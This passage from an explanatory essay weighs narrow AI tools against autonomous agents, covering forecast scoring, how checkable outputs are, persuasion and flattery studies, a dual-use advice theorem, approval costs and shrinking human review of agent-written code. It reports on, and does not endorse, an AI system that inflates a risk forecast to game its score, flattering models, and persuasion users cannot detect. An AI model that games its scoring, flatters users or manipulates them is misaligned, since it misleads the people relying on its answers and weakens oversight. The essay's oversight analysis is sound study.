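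A conditional forecast avoids the problem by giving a separate figure for each decision, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both figures are correct whatever the officials choose. This works only if the forecast affects infections entirely through the officials' decision. If it also frightens people into staying at home, the conditions have to include that reaction.

Scoring conditional forecasts is harder than making them. Suppose a regulator can guarantee a bank's deposits, which reduces the chance of a run from 20 to 1 per cent, but the guarantee is so expensive that the regulator would rather accept the 20 per cent risk. If an AI system forecasts both risks correctly, the regulator declines the guarantee, and the system's expected squared error is 0.16. If the system falsely puts the risk without a guarantee at 60 per cent, the regulator pays for the guarantee,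 and the system's correct forecast of 1 per cent has an expected squared error of only 0.0099. Nobody discovers the false figure, because nobody sees what would have happened without the guarantee.

One of the two solutions Boeken and colleagues offer is to score the system on how well the decision turns out for the person who makes it, with an added reward for accuracy. This aligns the system with that person but gives it a stake in outcomes, which LawZero's training is meant to avoid.

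Their other solution scores an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For example, if two identical banks could receive the same forecast p and respond independently, with outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, then

(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)

would have an expected value of (p − f)², where f is the true chance. It is zero for any accurate forecast, so 20 and 99 per cent would score equally well. The difficulty is finding two independent banks in the same situation. Such a score suits recommendations to thousands of shoppers much better than a warning about one country's banking system.

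### Outputs that are cheap to check

People don't need to trust the source of an answer if they can check the answer itself. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is the best case. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof may have taken a huge search, but checking it usually takes a computer minutes or less. A system with a hidden aim couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker by writing persuasively. People still have to make sure the proof is of the statement they meant.

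In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, including one that claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. People can rely on a formally proved result almost at once, because a mathematician mainly has to confirm that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should. Without a formal proof, specialists have to follow the whole argument, which may take months, because a single subtle gap may invalidate it.

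Programs are harder to verify than formal proofs because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose the company's conversion script handles 1,000 randomly chosen invoices correctly. A script that fails on 0.3 per cent of invoices would pass this test about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent, but that rate would still produce 3,000 mistakes in a million invoices.

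Random tests are also unlikely to catch errors in rare cases, such as invoices in a currency that no longer exists, and even less likely to catch a script that someone has designed to behave differently on a certain date. The company can add checks that don't depend on samples, such as comparing the totals in both databases. It can also keep the old records until it is satisfied, because a missed error does less harm if the company can undo the step that caused it.

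### Outputs that take years to check

A medical prediction is even harder to check. If a system gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack within five years, that estimate could be right whether or not the patient has one. Doctors would have to follow about 900 similar patients for five years to measure the true rate to within about two percentage points, and by then they may be using a different system.

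People may also have changed the result by acting on the prediction. If a warning leads a patient to take a drug that prevents the heart attack, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Separate predictions for treated and untreated patients would be more useful, but each patient is either treated or not, so only one of the two predictions can be checked. A trial that assigns treatment at random can test both sets of predictions, if it is ethical to leave some patients untreated.

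A ten-year government plan to reduce youth unemployment has almost none of these checks. The country can try only one plan at a time, and after ten years nobody can say with confidence what would have happened under another. A recession or a boom could hide whether the plan was good. People may even disagree about whether it succeeded, for instance if unemployment fell because young people emigrated.

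The government can still check parts of such a plan. Economists can verify its figures, officials can run a pilot in two cities, and a rival system can look for mistakes. The system could also forecast the effects of each measure after six months, giving people a reason to stop if the forecasts failed. But a good record on short forecasts isn't strong evidence about the tenth year, when the economy may have changed in ways that no pilot covered. Armstrong's concern about a tool's summaries of its own plans also applies most strongly here.

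LawZero's alternative is to trust the training when people can't check the answer. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to be "epistemically cautious", meaning rarely confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, for example, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the exact Bayesian answer is below 90 per cent. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks to zero with more training, but only by assuming that training makes the predictor's answers approach the Bayesian ones.

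The guarantee also concerns the share of failures among the questions people actually ask, so a few badly overconfident answers may remain. This matters little to someone who asks one ordinary question, but much more to a company that uses the answers to pick the best of 100,000 plans.

### How well people judge AI advice

People who can't check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it seems or how reliable they think its source is. Experiments show that even experts make mistakes when they judge answers this way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had been trained to use AI six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. The researchers gave half of the physicians advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 85 per cent for the group with sound advice.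 The trial was small and used written cases, but the physicians were free to ignore the advice and were better prepared than most users.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Developers usually test a tool alone, and the results are of little use in predicting the decisions people will make with it.

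Flattery makes the problem worse because people enjoy it. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. A flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. If developers train a question-answering system on such ratings, they will make its errors more appealing to the people who are supposed to notice them.

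The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested deliberate persuasion in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent 14 minutes chatting with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

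| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results significantly. In another experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p per person, and talking with an AI raised them by about 21p.

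The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This partly supports the idea behind low-bandwidth oracles, although a system that can write about 50 words at a time still changes minds as well as an expert. A system that could only choose from 32 answers would have far less room to persuade.

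The results on accuracy are the most worrying for people who rely on AI answers. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned something was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

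When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations. A short-lived effect may still be enough to get a plan approved at a meeting.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tool trained to answer accurately would manipulate its users, only that users would be unlikely to notice manipulation, at least in a conversation where they had no time to check the tool's claims. A company can reduce this risk by giving its reviewers sources, tests and a rival system's objections before asking for their opinion.

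### Advice that an attacker can also use

Even an accurate answer that people have checked may be unsafe to release, because someone may use it to cause harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to help a user upset a colleague. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what tactics to expect, it provided a list that would be just as useful to the bully.

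They then ask whether a sufficiently clever oracle could find advice that helps only the victim. They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The oracle can solve the game, but the players may not be able to without help. Their main theorem states that three conditions can't all hold:

- The oracle always gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
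- In at least one game, the attacker still lacks the information to work out his.
- The oracle gives both players the same advice, with everything they need to interpret it.

A small game shows why. A guard can protect an office or a warehouse, and a thief attacks one of them. An unguarded office loses 3 and an unguarded warehouse loses 1. The guard's best strategy is to protect the office 75 per cent of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 wherever the thief goes. The thief's best strategy is to attack the office with a probability x that makes the guard's two choices equally costly:

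1 − x = 3x, so x = 25 per cent.

The thief needs no help in a game this small, but in a very large game, the hard part may be finding which of thousands of options matter. When the oracle reveals the defender's strategy, it also reveals those options, and the attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve those equations and any problem the defender can solve, and that the oracle can't tell the two apart. If the oracle can identify who is asking, or can send a message that only the defender can decode, it can help only the defender. An oracle that never answers also satisfies the other two conditions, but it is useless. In practice, AI companies already give some powerful models only to vetted customers.

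Imperfect help may also be possible. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which the oracle has access to a fact that neither player knows. The defender's average payoff is one half whether the oracle always reveals the fact or never does, but it rises to three quarters if the oracle reveals the fact only in the cases that favour her. This supports guardrails that withhold some answers, but the designers have to know which answers help whom.

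When the players' interests aren't completely opposed, the mere presence of a helpful oracle can make the defender worse off. In one example, the defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes only a minor attack, leaving the defender with a payoff of 2. A helpful oracle will announce that the defender is strong whenever this is true, because the announcement deters the attacker. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5, although the oracle never said anything false. She would do better with an oracle that could commit in advance to staying silent.

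The theorem is about harm caused by people who read an oracle's answers, not about whether the oracle has goals or tells the truth. It also doesn't apply to most ordinary uses of an oracle, such as asking which database tables depend on one another, because the company usually has no opponent who gains whatever it loses. The result is most relevant to security questions. A complete list of the weaknesses in the company's new database would help its engineers fix them, but it would also show a thief where to break in.

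## What narrow tools can do without heavy human involvement

Even a correct and harmless answer from a narrow tool has no effect until someone acts on it. People also have to ask the questions and connect one task to the next, and an agent would need less of this work from them. The less of this work there is, and the less it slows down everything else, the closer tools come to being as useful as agents.

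### The work each tool leaves to people

| Tool | People's work before it runs | People's work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Question answerer | Noticing a problem and asking the right question about it | Interpreting the answer and acting on it |
| Plan proposer | Stating the aim and the limits | Judging the plan, carrying it out, and asking again when something changes |
| Task executor | Dividing the project into tasks and setting limits on each | Joining the results and handling whatever no task covered |

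Of the narrow tools, a question answerer usually leaves the most work to people. When a company is moving its database, for example, the tool's list of dependent tables doesn't cover the 300 invoices in a clerk's private spreadsheet. Someone has to suspect that the spreadsheet exists, find it and move the invoices.

People can still have much left to do after getting advice, as a laboratory trial shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use the internet either alone or with the leading language models of mid-2025. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared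 with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through nearly all the intermediate stages. But the models often suggested wrong materials for one task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial shows the limits of advice, but it doesn't show that agents would do better, because an agent without robotic hands would have left people the same manual work.

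A tool that proposes plans saves little time if planning wasn't the slow part. Suppose a company's staff need 40 hours to plan a move and 500 hours to carry it out. By Amdahl's law, even an instant, perfect plan would make the project only 540/500, or 1.08, times as fast. The tool is worth much more if a good plan avoids a disaster, or if other software can carry out the plan once the staff have approved it.

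Task executors carry out the individual tasks, and people coordinate them. If the company divides the move among 20 executors, 190 pairs of them might interfere with each other. Most never will, but someone has to know that the program converting customer numbers must finish before the one converting invoices starts. Drexler expected other services to do much of this coordination, leaving people to handle problems those services couldn't, such as a supplier changing its file format halfway through.

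### Jobs that need little from people

Translation tools need almost no human work between tasks, because the text is the only input. A company can read a foreign supplier's email immediately, although it may want a bilingual lawyer to check a translated contract.

AlphaFold predicts protein structures and scores how reliable each part of a prediction is, so a biologist knows which parts to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million of these predictions, far more than anyone could have supervised one by one. People still decide which proteins matter and what to do about them.

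A formal proof needs even less supervision, because a proof checker can verify it. Code with good tests needs almost as little. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of a 500,000-line program. Many of the tests for that conversion could come from running the old program, since the new one should give the same output for the same input. People would still have to decide whether the old output was what they wanted.

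In all these jobs, a person can state the request briefly, and the system needs no further decisions until it finishes. A tool is about as useful as an agent here, because an agent's freedom to choose its next step would add little.

### The cost of approving each step

Moving a database involves many more points where somebody might want to intervene. If it takes 1,000 steps of two seconds each, an agent finishes in about 33 minutes. If an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each step, the job takes nearly nine hours, or 16 times as long. A faster computer hardly helps, because approval takes up 94 per cent of the time.

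The tool looks much better next to doing the work by hand. If each step takes an engineer five minutes, the move takes 83 hours of labour. With the tool, the engineer spends 8 hours and 20 minutes on approvals, a tenth of that. The tool is 16 times slower than the agent but saves 90 per cent as much labour. A company that has a weekend for the move may not care about the difference in speed.

Approval also makes the job more reliable. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and errors are independent, 100 unchecked steps will all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Checks that catch and correct nine in ten errors raise this to 90 per cent.

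Engineers can approve steps in batches instead of one at a time, or they can let software pass the routine steps and show them only the exceptions. The next table compares these methods for the 1,000-step move, assuming that each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time. For batches, it assumes that an engineer spends three minutes on every 50 steps and catches 60 per cent of the errors. For exceptions, it assumes that the software flags 50 steps that include 80 per cent of the errors, and that the engineer catches nine in ten of those.

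| Approval | Engineer's time | Total time | Errors caught | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33 minutes | 0% | 37% |
| Every step | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 53 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 20 batches of 50 steps | 1 hour | 1 hour 33 minutes | 60% | 67% |
| 50 flagged steps | 25 minutes | 58 minutes | 72% | 76% |

Approval by exception works well in this example because the software is good at finding suspicious steps. If it picked 50 steps at random, the chance that every step was right would be 38 per cent. With batch approval, if the system carries out a batch before the engineer reads it, dozens of later steps may already depend on a mistake, so the company must be able to undo them.

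A sensible company would combine the methods. An engineer would approve the few irreversible steps, such as wiping the old server, and automatic tests would check the rest. The company would get most of the agent's speed, but the system would also be more like an agent because it would take most steps without human approval.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

These figures assume that the engineer removes errors and never adds any. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested that kind of assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

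Combining people and AI worked less well for decisions than for creating content such as text. It tended to improve results where people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. Most of these experiments predate capable chatbots, but some later results are similar. In the medical experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues, for example, people who consulted a language model did far worse than the model did alone.

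As systems improve, having a person approve their work may no longer make it more accurate on average. But average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A company might accept slightly slower or less accurate work from its engineers in return for having one person who would refuse to wipe a server that holds the only copy of its invoices.

### Long tasks and the need to check

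How much work people can hand over without checking depends on how reliably a system completes tasks of different lengths. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this reliability with time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR records how long people take to do each task, runs a model on it about eight times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it the more useful number for deciding what to delegate without review.

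If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(T₅₀ / t),

where b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon was about four hours. Taking 16 hours as exact gives b = 0.69, and the odds of success are then simply T₅₀/t. They are even at 16 hours, 4 to 1 at four hours, and 99 to 1 only at about ten minutes. METR has too few long tasks to measure the upper end of this curve well, and the ten-minute figure extends the curve beyond the two published points. Still, the calculation shows why a system that can sometimes do two days' work may need checking several times an hour.

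Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and about nine minutes for work inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty software. He also notes that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, who are slower than experts in a particular system.

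Low reliability reduces the advantage of agents over tools. If someone has to check an agent's work every 15 minutes, using the agent isn't much faster than giving a tool a series of short tasks and checking the result of each. The advantage grows as agents become more reliable, so a comparison made in 2026 may not hold for long.

### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Programmers have more experience than most people in working with AI at scale. They usually submit changes to a program as a pull request, a bundle of edits that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. Approving changes in batches like this has become harder to sustain.

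A mid-sized software company set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues over the same months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Other things at the company were changing too, so the more cautious of the study's main estimates of AI's effect is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase.

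The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
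| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Late in the study, the company began to let software approve some changes on its own, which is close to approval by exception. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. These results are encouraging, but He and colleagues point out that such measures don't detect slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

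Public software projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50 per cent before such agents were in use to below 30 per cent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

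These studies measure agents more than tools, and the agents were faster partly because people checked their work less. A fair comparison would include the time for the review that the agents' work should have had, or count the extra risk the company took on.

### From code to finished software

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared their later output. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases.

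Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that comes after writing the code, such as reviewing it and preparing a product for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that a lot more of one makes up for very little of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

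where C is the amount of code and H is the human work on it, both starting at 1. Tripling the code raises output by 24 per cent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Output could rise further if developers spent the time they saved on reviewing and releasing, because H would then rise too.

The study also comes closer than any other here to comparing a tool with an agent. Autocomplete is a tool because it suggests the next lines of code and the developer accepts or rejects them. It increased the lines of code developers wrote by 228 per cent and their releases by 10 per cent. Agents that worked alongside a developer increased lines by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, so their lead over autocomplete was much smaller in releases than in lines of code.

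A tool that increases releases by half as much as an agent does is far less useful. But the agents also used newer and stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much they gained from their freedom to act. To measure that, someone would have to give one group of developers the latest model as a tool and another group the same model as an agent. It's also unclear how valuable the extra releases were. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several large online stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

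### Research when the question is still open

In AI research, agents now do a great deal of work between human decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. An automated classifier judged the agents' performance. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

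OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimated that between March and October the share of such tasks the agents completed on their own rose from 13 to 35 per cent, and from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise might come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The results differed greatly by type of work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two further figures from the same update.

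| Work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The agents did best at answering technical questions and warning when a training run goes wrong, two jobs that a narrow tool could also do. Neither job requires a system that can pursue a project for days. Agents have more to offer in the other jobs, but they still fail at those most of the time when working on their own.

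In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

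The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the surrounding software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

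The agents lacked judgement about the research itself. They began with ideas much like those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on a method after five. Both had AI reviewers that pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction, and they finished with more than half of their money unspent.

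Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. The obvious way to divide this kind of work is for a researcher to decide which ideas deserve a better test and for task executors to build and run those tests. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but the agents went wrong in the decisions it would leave to the researcher.

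Newer tests also showed a weakness in models' judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included a task in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

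Even so, agents may speed up a research organisation considerably. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in a separate study of Anthropic, estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, though Naam cites economists who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If AI did double the speed of the work, the parts that people still did at their old pace took at most half of the original time. The study doesn't estimate how much of the gain the same models would have given as tools, with researchers starting each task and reading each result.

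### Organisations, markets and battles

Narrow tools leave more for people to do in running an organisation than in research, because much of the work is noticing tasks that nobody has assigned. Suppose the tools handle 95 per cent of the 400 matters that reach a company each day. If the other 20 take ten minutes each, a manager spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on them. That is a large saving, but the remaining matters are likely to be the hardest, such as a quarrel between departments or a customer who may be about to leave. To settle them well, the manager also has to keep up with what the tools did with the other 380.

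An agent could take over some of those 20, but only if it could be trusted with decisions whose results may take months to appear. Research suggests that agents are weakest at such decisions. Narrow tools may therefore be nearly as useful as agents for now in a slow-moving organisation, because both need a competent manager.

High-speed trading is too fast for a person to approve each order. A program that can act every millisecond has 30,000 chances to trade in the 30 seconds a person might take to approve one order, and by then the price has probably moved. Firms that trade at this speed let the program act within preset limits, such as how much it may buy and how much it may lose before it stops. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty update made its software send millions of unintended orders. Having a person approve each order would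 have prevented the loss, but it would also have made trading at that speed impossible. An automatic limit on losses could have stopped the program early without slowing its normal work.

Some weapons pose the same problem. A missile that appears 14 kilometres from a ship and travels at 700 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. Navies therefore have guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches on that mode. Like the trading program, such a gun can count as a task executor, because people choose its task, the area it covers and when to turn it off.

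Narrow systems can act very fast if people can describe the task and its limits in advance. That becomes much harder when an opponent is looking for a way around those limits. If an enemy starts sending decoys, or a rival trader learns to provoke the program into bad trades, a person has to notice and change the tool's rules, whereas an agent might adapt within seconds. In such contests, a tool that is 16 times slower may be useless, however much labour it saves.
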